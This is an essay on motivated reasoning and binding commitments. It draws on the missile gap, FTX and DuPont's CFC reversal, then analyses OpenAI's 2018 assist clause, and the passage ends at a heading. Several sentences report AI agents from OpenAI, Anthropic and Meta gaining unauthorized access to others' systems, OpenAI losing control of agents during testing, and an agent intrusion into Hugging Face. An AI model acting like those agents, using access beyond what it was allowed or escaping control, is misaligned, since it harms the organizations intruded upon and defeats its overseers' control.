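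The US Air Force stood to gain the most, since it would operate most of the new missiles, and its contractors would profit from building them. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign, although, according to Military Wiki, the CIA's director had briefed him in July on how much the estimates differed. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also benefited. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American alarm made his threats more effective.

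Nobody in Washington knew how many missiles the Soviets had. An internal history by the CIA (1975) describes "an information gap of major proportions" that closed only in late 1961. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, which ended the flights. In 1958, the official estimate allowed for as many as 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1961 or 1962. In February 1960, it predicted 35 on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. Two months later, a group of analysts from several agencies reported that they could find only one operational launch site in the country.

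The agencies then re-examined the evidence for a new estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, and still could not agree. For mid-1961, the Air Force expected about 200 missiles, the CIA's director about 150, and the Army and Navy about 50. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so each service's number suited its budget. Differences in officers' training and in their assumptions about Soviet plans may also explain the disagreement. But the evidence was so limited that it could support almost any figure, and such ambiguity makes motivated reasoning easier.

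The CIA's talking paper *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) conceded that the official estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it. It blamed the impression that the sudden Soviet successes of 1957 had made on analysts, politicians and the public. The CIA had helped write those estimates, so it had an interest in this account too. Still, the shock was real, and it explains why people who did not stand to profit from missile sales were also alarmed.

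American Corona satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. The encyclopedia article *Missile gap* recounts that two incoming defense officials, Robert McNamara and Roswell Gilpatric, personally examined them the following January. Gilpatric firmly believed that the Soviets had more missiles than the United States, and Soviet launchers were large enough to spot easily, but the two men found none. That September, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50 in mid-1961. Historians now usually say that the Soviets had four operational ICBMs, so even the lower estimate was too high. The United States had several dozen, so the gap was in its favor.

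The United States kept building missiles anyway, and by 1967 it had deployed 1,000 new Minutemen. Officials could defend them on other grounds, such as the need for a force that could survive any attack. Congress and the Air Force had also come to expect a large program. Some historians think the American lead was one of Khrushchev's reasons for secretly putting missiles in Cuba in 1962. If they are right, weapons meant to deter an attack helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

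### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research. As a student, he had met the philosopher William MacAskill, who suggested that he "earn to give" by taking a highly paid job in finance and donating the money. Bankman-Fried said in an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast that this advice was definitely helpful.

He also thought that donors should take much bigger risks than people spending money on themselves. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* repeats an example of this view from 80,000 Hours. Someone offered $1 million for certain or a 10% chance of $15 million should take the million, because the first million changes a person's life far more than the next fourteen. But a donor offered the same choice in billions should gamble, because the gamble is worth $1.5 billion on average. The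 argument for gambling holds only if the fifteenth billion does nearly as much good as the first, and if losing does no harm beyond the lost donation.

In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, 2022). Bankman-Fried was willing to play, with some caveats, and to keep playing double or nothing. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected number is 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 840.

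The argument suited Bankman-Fried because it made getting rich as fast as possible a moral duty. His wealth had grown from about $1 million to about $20 billion. The causes he supported also stood to gain from his success. 80,000 Hours called him the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, and presented him as a model for others. After the collapse, it added a note to its interview with him saying it no longer endorsed that view of him.

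Bankman-Fried told customers their money was safe while, without their knowledge, he spent it on real estate, political contributions and investments, according to the appeals court ruling quoted by WSB-TV. Some people close to him knew more than the customers did. Several of Alameda's early staff had left in 2018 over concerns about how he ran the firm. Caroline Ellison, who later ran Alameda and had dated him, testified that he wanted it to put $3 billion into speculative investments in 2021 (Michigan Public, 2023). He had asked her to model what this would do to the firm's balance sheet, so he had at least considered the danger.

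In 2022, the cryptocurrency market crashed, and Alameda's net assets fell from $40 billion to $10 billion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and in November FTX filed for bankruptcy. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. At his sentencing in March 2024, he admitted to mistakes, and his side blamed a shortage of ready cash. A prosecutor answered that Bankman-Fried had stolen more than $8 billion, and Judge Lewis Kaplan said he had never shown remorse for his crimes, Fortune (2024) reports. Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

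Some of the bets later paid off, and gains on FTX's stake in Anthropic helped to repay customers (White, *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*). On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the jury should have heard more evidence that his investments were sound. The court upheld his conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order on June 12, 2026. It held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). In September, he asked the Supreme Court to review the case (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

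People still disagree about whether Bankman-Fried's philosophy caused the fraud or only made it look principled. Ellison's testimony is the best evidence that it was a cause. She said he did not think rules such as "don't lie" or "don't steal" fit into his utilitarianism, and that his view made her more willing to lie and steal over time (Katersky, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says*). Her account may have been self-serving, since she had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, and a philosophy is a more flattering explanation than greed. But she was also describing her own crimes in detail. Judge Kaplan took the philosophy seriously enough to call Bankman-Fried a man willing to flip a coin for the continued existence of life on Earth (quoted in Cowen, 2024, *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*).

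However, Bankman-Fried said shortly after the collapse that the "ethics stuff" was "mostly a front", according to Futurism. Many people have also stolen from customers without any philosophy. His own standard did not clearly justify the theft, because an honest calculation would have included the chance of collapse and the damage to customers and to the charities that relied on him.

His philosophy probably explains the size of his bets better than it explains the stealing. He described his appetite for risk openly, in interviews where doing so did him no obvious good. But to gamble with other people's deposits, he also had to believe that ordinary rules did not bind him. He may have drawn that belief from his philosophy, or adopted it because he wanted the money. Nobody can say what he would have done without the philosophy, but some of his former admirers concluded that rules against lying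 and stealing should hold regardless of the calculated benefit of breaking them.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont's argument is a useful test of how much convenience alone should count against a conclusion. It was not a reversal argument, since limiting a harmful chemical both looks good and is good.

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would break down high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, said for more than a decade that the science was too uncertain to justify broad controls. In September 1986, it changed its position and argued that a limit on CFCs would be a sensible precaution if it applied worldwide.

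DuPont could benefit from its new position, even though it sold about $600 million of CFCs a year, roughly 2% of its revenue. Many companies could make CFCs cheaply, but the likely substitutes were harder to make, and DuPont was better placed than most of its competitors to develop them. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless the law restricted CFCs. A worldwide limit would also stop foreign producers from undercutting DuPont. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, recalled that some European companies suspected DuPont of having substitutes secretly ready. They were right that DuPont might profit, but it had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980 and still needed years to bring them to market.

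By 1986, scientists with no stake in CFCs had much stronger evidence of a problem. In 1985, a British team had reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring, though nobody had yet proved why. Governments agreed in September 1987 to halve CFC production, but DuPont resisted going further. On March 4, 1988, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a panel organized by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the Northern Hemisphere. Later that month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The prospect of profit had not changed in those three weeks, so the new evidence probably did influence the decision.

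The case for limits was correct. CFCs were the main cause of the damage. According to a 2022 scientific assessment backed by the United Nations, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Some of the substitutes strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

Anyone who dismissed DuPont's position in 1986 because the company stood to profit would have been wrong, as would anyone who trusted its doubts about the science ten years earlier, when doubt was profitable. Legislators did better to rely on the atmospheric scientists, whose measurements they could accept without knowing DuPont's motives.

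### How much four cases can prove

Cases like these can show how a particular failure happens. Rotblat's colleagues joined a project because of a rival. By the time the rival dropped out, they had careers, an unfinished experiment and a new enemy to think about, so the work continued without anyone having to lie. After September 1961, officials likewise found new reasons to build missiles they had first wanted because of a Soviet lead that did not exist. Both cases prove that people can keep acting on an argument after its premise has failed, though DuPont's case proves that a convenient conclusion can be true.

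Historical cases provide almost no evidence of how often such arguments fail or turn out to be right. Suppose people have made 200 important arguments of this kind, and 20 failed memorably. A writer looking for examples will choose from those 20, and the list will look the same whether or not the other 180 were sound. Failures that end in a trial or a declassified file are easy to find. A weapons program that prevented a war leaves no such evidence, because nobody can observe the war that did not happen. Luck also affects which cases become known as failures. If the cryptocurrency market had kept rising for a few more years, Bankman-Fried might have replaced the customer money he took, and people might still cite him as proof that bold bets do good.

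Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. The report of a single Soviet launch site looks decisive now, but in April 1960 analysts had photographs of only part of the Soviet Union.

To estimate how often such arguments fail, researchers would need a list of cases chosen without looking at the outcomes, rather than four famous ones. For example, they could list every large weapons program that a government justified by pointing to a rival's program, and count how many of those rivals were as close to succeeding as officials said. The count would not show whether each program did more good than harm, but it would give a starting probability for a premise that frontier AI developers also rely on, that their rivals are as close as they say.

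## How rules and advance commitments restrain later reasoning

After Germany dropped out of the race for an atomic bomb, most of the scientists at Los Alamos found other reasons to carry on. Someone who expects to be tempted by such new reasons can decide beforehand what she will do and make the decision hard to reverse.

Ulysses is the usual example of an advance commitment. In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns him that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it anyway, so he blocks his men's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. When the song begins, he struggles to get free, but the crew can't hear it and keep rowing.

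Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, built a theory of self-binding on the story of Ulysses and the Sirens. According to Verbeek, Elster defines commitment as acting now in a way that leaves you fewer options later. A firm resolution to sail past the Sirens would not count, because Ulysses could still turn the ship. Elster also doubted that a resolution would work, because he held that people choose whatever they prefer at the moment of choice, and Ulysses would prefer the Sirens once he heard them.

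*Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses the traditional view that people make commitments while calm to prevent impassioned decisions later. An executive who drops a safety promise is rarely acting on passion, and has more likely been persuaded by a well-argued memo. Deciding early can still help him, because an interest in the conclusion seems to bias people mostly while they are taking in the evidence, as it did in the experiment with the Texas lawsuit.

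### Rules for oneself and promises to others

Buterin advises people never to work for a company that is speeding up fully autonomous AI. A researcher who follows this advice has made a rule for herself. She knows what she meant by it and has only her conscience to enforce it.

When a company makes a public promise, the directors who adopt it may leave before it applies, and their successors never agreed to it. Staff, customers and regulators may also trust the company more because of the promise, so the directors benefit when they make it and give something up only if they later have to keep it. Examples include OpenAI's assist clause, its promise to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project close to AGI, and Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause.

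Institutions often use commitments to restrain someone else. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) explains that he saw constitutions as a way for a people to bind itself until the historian Jens Arup Seip remarked, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but close to the truth, and points out that Ulysses put wax in the rowers' ears as well as binding himself. OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence, for example, would bind its rivals too. A shared rule may well work better, since nobody who keeps it falls behind, but a company gives up less by proposing one than by restraining itself alone.

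Commitments to oneself are also hard to enforce. The other party to a contract can sue, but a person who makes a promise to herself can release herself whenever she likes. A summary of Stephen Holmes's *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* identifies this as the basic problem with self-binding. A company's promise to the public has much the same weakness, because members of the public usually can't sue over it and the board can vote to change it.

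### The case for hard rules

The argument for following a rule even when an exception looks right has four premises:

1. In certain situations, people's judgment is biased in a predictable direction.
2. They can't reliably notice or correct the bias at the time.
3. They can describe those situations beforehand in terms that do not depend on the biased judgment.
4. Mistaken exceptions would do more harm than justified exceptions would do good.

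Yudkowsky made a well-known version of this argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggested that people run on "corrupted hardware". Someone may sincerely seek power to help his tribe and then use it for himself, because ancestors who behaved this way had more descendants. His feeling that taking over would be righteous is therefore poor evidence that it would help the tribe. Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He deliberately did not write "even when it *seems* to benefit the tribe", because people would answer that in their case it really does.

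The argument does not depend on the evolutionary explanation, which is speculative. The experiments on debaters and bargainers support the first two premises more directly. People came to favor whichever side they were assigned, and warning bargainers about this bias did not reduce it.

Yudkowsky also imagined creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm that their self-serving actions do to others. They would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. So a good rule has to counter the particular bias of the person who follows it. An AI executive might need a rule against building certain systems, while a campaigner whose career depends on public alarm might need one that makes her publish reassuring results.

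Buterin defends hard rules with rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that lead to the best results overall instead of judging each act by its own results. Someone who cares only about consequences can therefore accept a hard rule. Yudkowsky likewise calls his principle "consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up".

Rules also affect how far other people trust the person who follows them. In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on human feedback, writes that when he imagines choosing an action, he pretends that choosing it makes everyone know he is the kind of person who would choose it. If he is tempted to share a friend's secret, he takes into account that the friend, knowing he would share it, might never have told him. A developer thinking of dropping a safety promise could likewise ask who would have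 joined the company, or held back from regulating it, if they had known it would drop the promise.

Christiano argues that other people's reactions give someone reason to avoid misconduct even when it is unlikely to be discovered, because people react more strongly to misconduct that they had little chance of detecting. If Alice has a 5% chance of catching Bob instead of a 50% chance, she has reason to react about ten times as strongly when she does catch him, which leaves his expected loss about the same.

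But Christiano rejects the rule that one must never break a promise. He finds it too demanding, because the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any. He also thinks it does not go far enough, since someone who keeps only the literal terms of his promises is not a very good ally. He treats breaking a promise as a downside, often a very large one, and weighs it with the others.

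Weighing each promise leaves room for the bias that a hard rule is meant to exclude, because a person can misjudge the weights. Others may also trust him less if they know he is weighing. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) observes that people more easily trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect his reputation. Six years after his essay, Christiano still broadly endorsed it, but thought that his attempts to justify moral norms purely by their consequences had involved "some motivated cognition and philosophical error".

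### Whether it is irrational to keep the rule

Following a rule looks irrational if breaking it really would do more good. Philosophers call following it anyway "rule worship". Defenders of rules usually reply that the person deciding knows only that breaking the rule seems better to her.

Suppose a manager has 1,000 chances to break a safety rule, and breaking it would be best in 10 of them. She recognizes 9 of those. But she is slightly biased, and wrongly sees an exception in 5% of the other 990 cases, or about 50. Only 9 of her 59 exceptions, or 15%, would be right. She would do better to keep the rule every time, unless a justified exception does at least five and a half times as much good as a mistaken one does harm.

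The answer changes if justified exceptions are common. If breaking the rule were best in 300 of the 1,000 cases, and she were just as accurate, about 89% of her exceptions would be right. Hard rules therefore suit acts that are nearly always wrong, such as fraud. The case for a rule against training more powerful models is weaker, because people disagree about how often that is wrong. A defender of the race argument would say it is often right.

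Philosophers sometimes remove the uncertainty by asking whether you would push one innocent person in front of a train if you knew for certain that this was the only way to save five. Yudkowsky replies that no human can be that certain, but admits that this reply seems to him like a dodge. He accepts that a well-designed AI with accurate estimates might be right to sacrifice the one. But he writes that he would not push anyone himself, or steal from banks to fund his altruistic projects. Bankman-Fried's fraud, exposed 14 years after Yudkowsky wrote this, was similar to the bank theft example.

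A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that an ideal utilitarian needs no special principle of integrity, because he already considers how breaking his word would affect others' trust. A reply cited the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man stranded in the desert. A driver will take him to town only if she believes he will pay her afterward. A man who looks only at future consequences may have no reason to pay once he is in town. If the driver can tell that he reasons this way, she leaves him in the desert, so he would do better to be someone who keeps his promises.

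### Contracts to quit smoking

Economists have tested whether commitments help people resist ordinary temptation. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial with 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered 781 of them a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. The smokers then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the savings of those who passed and gave to charity the savings of those who failed. Only 83 people, or 11%, signed up. On average they deposited about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income.

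A surprise test came a year after the offer, when nobody had money at stake. The smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, an increase of more than a third. But 66% of those who signed failed to quit.

The contract may explain only part of the gain. In the largest group of smokers, 18% of tested people who had declined the contract passed the surprise test, compared with 14% of the control group. The researchers suggest that hearing about the contract may have encouraged some people to quit, though the difference could also be due to chance. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* adds that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the bank's deposit collectors, who visited many clients every week.

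Most people avoid contracts that put their own money at risk. In an American trial, *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, 90% of smokers accepted a program that paid them to quit, but only 13.7% accepted one that also required a $150 deposit. Halpern and his colleagues estimated that among people who would accept either, the deposit raised the share who had quit at six months by 13.2 percentage points. The program without a deposit helped more people overall because so few accepted the deposit.

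People who set their own penalties tend to set them too low. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2015) offered low-income Filipinos a savings account that required regular deposits and let them choose the fine for missing them. The offer raised average savings considerably, but 80% of clients chose the smallest fine allowed and 55% defaulted, typically losing about a day's wages. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization, notes that people failed to follow through at similar rates in many other commitment trials.

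### Five features of a promise that binds

The smoking contract shows what a promise needs to hold when its maker wants to break it. Its trigger, a urine test, was observable. The bank judged the result, so smokers could not decide for themselves that one cigarette didn't matter. Breaking the contract had a cost, and clients could not change the terms partway through.

It also had narrow escape clauses. For example, a client who missed the test because he was working elsewhere got three more weeks, not a refund. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a savings account with similarly strict exceptions. Clients could withdraw early only with a hospital bill, a death certificate for a relative or official proof that they were moving away. After six months, nobody had used these exceptions. A year after the offer, average savings had risen 81 percentage points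 more among people who received it than in the control group.

An AI company could promise to pause in words that have none of these features:

> We will pause training if our models become too dangerous to develop responsibly. We will review this policy as circumstances change.

Or it could make the same promise with all five:

> If the national AI institute finds that one of our models can copy itself to outside servers in at least 5 of 20 trials of its published test, we will stop training more capable models within seven days. We will resume only when the institute certifies that our safeguards meet its published standard. If we break this promise, an escrow agent will pay $5 billion of our money to a fund for safety research. Only a court can suspend the promise, for up to 30 days at a time. Any amendment needs the institute's consent and takes effect a year after we publish it.

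A company could make the weaker promise sincerely and still never pause, because its own managers would decide what "dangerous" and "responsibly" meant. Even in the stronger version, the penalty may be too small. For a company worth $1 trillion, $5 billion is 0.5% of its value, and its managers might choose to pay it and carry on.

Companies often make commitments with most of these features, though usually to suppliers. Anthropic, for example, has made enormous commitments to buy computing power. Such contracts normally specify amounts and dates, and the supplier can sue if the customer does not pay. They also make a later pause more expensive, because the company needs revenue to pay its bills. A developer's commitments to grow can therefore be much more binding than its commitments to stop.

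The trials apply only partly to companies. A smoker who relapses often still wishes she could quit, whereas managers who have accepted a reversal argument no longer want to keep the promise. She also loses nothing when her neighbor goes on smoking, but a developer that pauses can lose customers to rivals. Her contract ended after six months with a cheap test, while a promise about AGI might not apply for ten years and might depend on something nobody yet knows how to measure. Unlike a smoker, a company has lawyers, a board and outside auditors to help it keep its promises. John's result probably applies best to companies, since a company that writes its own promise also chooses the penalty for breaking it.

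### The case against binding

Circumstances change in ways that the person making a promise did not foresee. In discussing constitutions, *Ulysses Unbound* quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who gave the Persians as an example of a people with laws that even their king could not repeal. He cited chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel, in which officials persuade King Darius to sign an irrevocable decree that then forces him to throw his trusted minister Daniel to the lions.

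A rule can also become too loose even if its wording stays the same. Suppose a developer promises to cap the computing power it uses to train any model. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability tenfold each year, then after two years the developer could stay within the cap and train a model that would originally have needed 100 times that much computing power.

In an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) describes asking his students how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who orders them to tie him to the mast or the one who later begs to be released. Circe had told Ulysses exactly what to expect, so the crew could safely ignore what he wanted later. An AI company has no such reliable forecast, and its managers will usually know more about AI when a promise applies than they did when they made it.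 A promise that keeps them from acting on misleading arguments would also keep them from acting on valid warnings. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic is among those who have argued against binding promises.

It helps if amending a commitment is slow but possible and requires an outsider's consent. A good reason for changing a commitment should still look good months later, and to someone who gains nothing from the change. But if rivals are only weeks apart, a long delay could do real harm, and a short one would give outsiders little time to examine the reason.

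People can also follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. The bank in the smoking trial arranged the six-month test up to four weeks in advance, and a smoker could pass by abstaining for a few days. Some savers in the trial by Ashraf and colleagues could withdraw their money only when the balance reached a target. They could have borrowed the missing amount from a friend for five minutes, though there was no sign that anyone did. An AI developer could stop a training run just below a limit and call the next run an update to the same model.

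Raising the penalty for breaking a commitment makes it more tempting to deny that its trigger has been reached. Managers who would never openly break a promise may find reasons to doubt the test, especially if a positive result would cost them billions. Suppose a dangerous model sets off an alarm 90% of the time. If the developer can run the test three times and keep the result it likes best, the chance of at least one clean result is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%. An outside judge who fixes the number of tests in advance can prevent this, but the developer then has a strong reason to influence who the judge is and how hard the test is.

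## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI was worried that the late stages of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

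People who have spent years building AGI at one company are likely to conclude that the company must win because it is the safe one. The assist clause, as this promise is known, works against that conclusion. The argument for racing assumes that someone worse would otherwise win, so it gives OpenAI no reason to keep racing against an equally careful project. OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

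But the clause does not apply to careless rivals, and elsewhere in the Charter OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The company could therefore keep racing, without openly breaking its promise, by deciding that whoever was ahead was careless.

### What stepping aside could achieve

The race model of Armstrong and his colleagues shows how the clause could reduce risk. If every team's capability is public and the enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.8, OpenAI has 1.5 and a third company has 1.1. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so the probability of disaster is 70%. If OpenAI drops out, the leader is 0.7 ahead of the third company, and the probability falls to 30%.

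If the third company's capability is 1.45 instead, OpenAI's withdrawal reduces the risk only to 65%. This case is closer to 2026, when several developers were within months of the leader. Assistance could then matter more than withdrawal. If OpenAI's chips and researchers raised the leader's capability by another 0.3, the risk would fall to 35%. The model assumes the leader spends its larger lead on safety, though it could also use the extra chips to reach AGI sooner.

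### Four undefined terms

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned". If a good mission statement is enough, every leading developer qualifies. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) points out that they all claim to benefit humanity, and quotes nearly interchangeable statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If a project must also avoid concentrating power, as the Charter requires of OpenAI, then OpenAI's managers could reject almost any rival, because any project about to build AGI first will soon be very powerful.

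"Safety-conscious" is just as open to interpretation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, notes that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. If such an incident disqualifies Anthropic, it also disqualifies OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It would be fairer to ask whether the rival is at least as careful as OpenAI, but OpenAI's own managers would make that comparison.

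The Charter defines AGI, but it doesn't specify whether the definition covers physical work or how to tell that a project is close to AGI. OpenAI was more precise when a large investor's rights depended on the term. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a separate agreement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies reportedly defined AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit, and in October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration. That arrangement appears to have ended in April 2026. OpenAI has not published a similar test or named a panel for the assist clause.

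Even the typical trigger is ambiguous, because "success" could mean building AGI at all or building it first. Suppose three equally matched companies each have a 70% chance of building AGI within two years. If success means building it at all, both of OpenAI's rivals meet the condition, and OpenAI has to choose which one to help. But neither rival meets it if success means building AGI first, because each company's chance of coming first is at most one in three. The clause would then not apply in a race among equals, which is the situation OpenAI said it was worried about.

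"Assist" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over chips, staff and model weights. It's unclear whether OpenAI would have to stop selling ChatGPT or only stop training more powerful models. A full withdrawal would be extremely expensive. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster. The rival would also have to accept the help, and a deal between two leading developers could bring antitrust trouble, as the talks about a slowdown did.

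### From Microsoft's investment to the restructuring

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, and Microsoft invested in it that year. The clause still had some force on paper, because the for-profit arm's operating agreement put the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the Microsoft deal, whose top item was preserving the clause. Altman agreed. According to a passage from The New Yorker in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Amodei discovered as the deal was closing that it now included a provision letting Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled.

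Amodei now runs the rival OpenAI would most likely help, so he has an interest in how people remember this. But he made the demand before Anthropic existed, and Tech Brew reports that his notes show him arguing for the clause. A veto over mergers would not have stopped OpenAI from sharing research or ending a training run. But it would have let an investor block a merger, the most complete form of assistance, and the investor had strong reasons to do so.

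In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. Its original plan, from December 2024, did not mention the Charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object to the change in return for concessions. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new company would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

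Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) interprets this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. It quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But it concludes that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company.

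The California agreement requires OpenAI to give the state 21 days' notice before its nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or control, but it does not list changes to the Charter among those that require notice. The agreement identifies the Charter by its web address and does not reproduce the text, so it's unclear whether the agreement allows OpenAI to edit the page.

Another provision, which may be more useful, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, on safety and security issues. The Charter puts the assist clause under the heading "Long-term safety", so there is a good argument that a decision about it is a safety issue. OpenAI has not said publicly how broadly it interprets "safety and security issues".

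The table compares the original promise with the five features of a binding commitment, and shows what the California agreement added.

| Feature | 2018 Charter | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Observable trigger | Partly. It has a number and a time limit, but nobody can observe a rival's probability of success. | No change |
| Outside judge | None | A San Francisco court can settle disputes over the agreement, but no outsider has the job of assessing the trigger. |
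| Cost of breaking it | Damage to OpenAI's reputation | The state could sue if OpenAI stopped publishing the Charter. |
| Hard to change | No | Partly. OpenAI needs the state's consent to end the agreement, but perhaps not to reword the Charter. |
| Narrow exceptions | No. The trigger is only "typical", and OpenAI would negotiate the terms each time. | No change |

The lack of an outside judge is probably the most serious weakness, because even a small bias could decide whether OpenAI stops competing. Suppose a neutral observer would put a rival's chance of success at 53%. If OpenAI's directors underestimate it by 3.5 points, half the gap between the two sides in the debating experiments, they will put it at 49.5% and keep competing.

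California has sued OpenAI over the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, along with similar incidents, and accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. If OpenAI privately abandoned its promise to stop competing and assist but kept publishing it, a state lawyer might argue that this was misleading too. That would be a new and uncertain case, and a court would probably find it easier to punish the deception than to order OpenAI to help a competitor.

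### Altman's new principles

In *Our principles* (April 26, 2026), Altman listed five principles that guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The assist clause is not among them. Altman wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding further, which is the closest the document comes to the clause.

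The new wording is a much weaker commitment. OpenAI could collaborate with Anthropic on a safety test for a month and then go back to competing. The new wording also has no trigger and does not require anyone to give up the lead. It is easier to keep because it requires less, and it covers situations that the old clause left out, such as a danger that every developer needs to work on at once.

Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman did not say so, and he promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". If the assist clause no longer applies, the company owes the public an explanation of when, how, and why that changed. As of September, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause in it, and according to Not For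 Private Gain, the company had given little public indication of how it regarded the obligation.

OpenAI may have a principled reason for dropping the clause. Altman's first principle is to resist the concentration of power, and a promise to commit the company's resources to the leading project could leave that project with no serious competitor. Desmarais quotes a blog post from the same month in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the only solution was "for no one to have the ring". In November, when OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence, it again defended competition as a protection against concentrated power.

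This concern is reasonable. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant lab would be a bigger worry than several winners. But OpenAI knew that AGI could concentrate power when it made the promise in 2018, since the Charter warns against this. The argument also became much more convenient for OpenAI once it was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and had close rivals. If OpenAI now thinks the clause is dangerous, it could say so and ask the attorneys general to agree to a better one.

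### Whether the trigger was met

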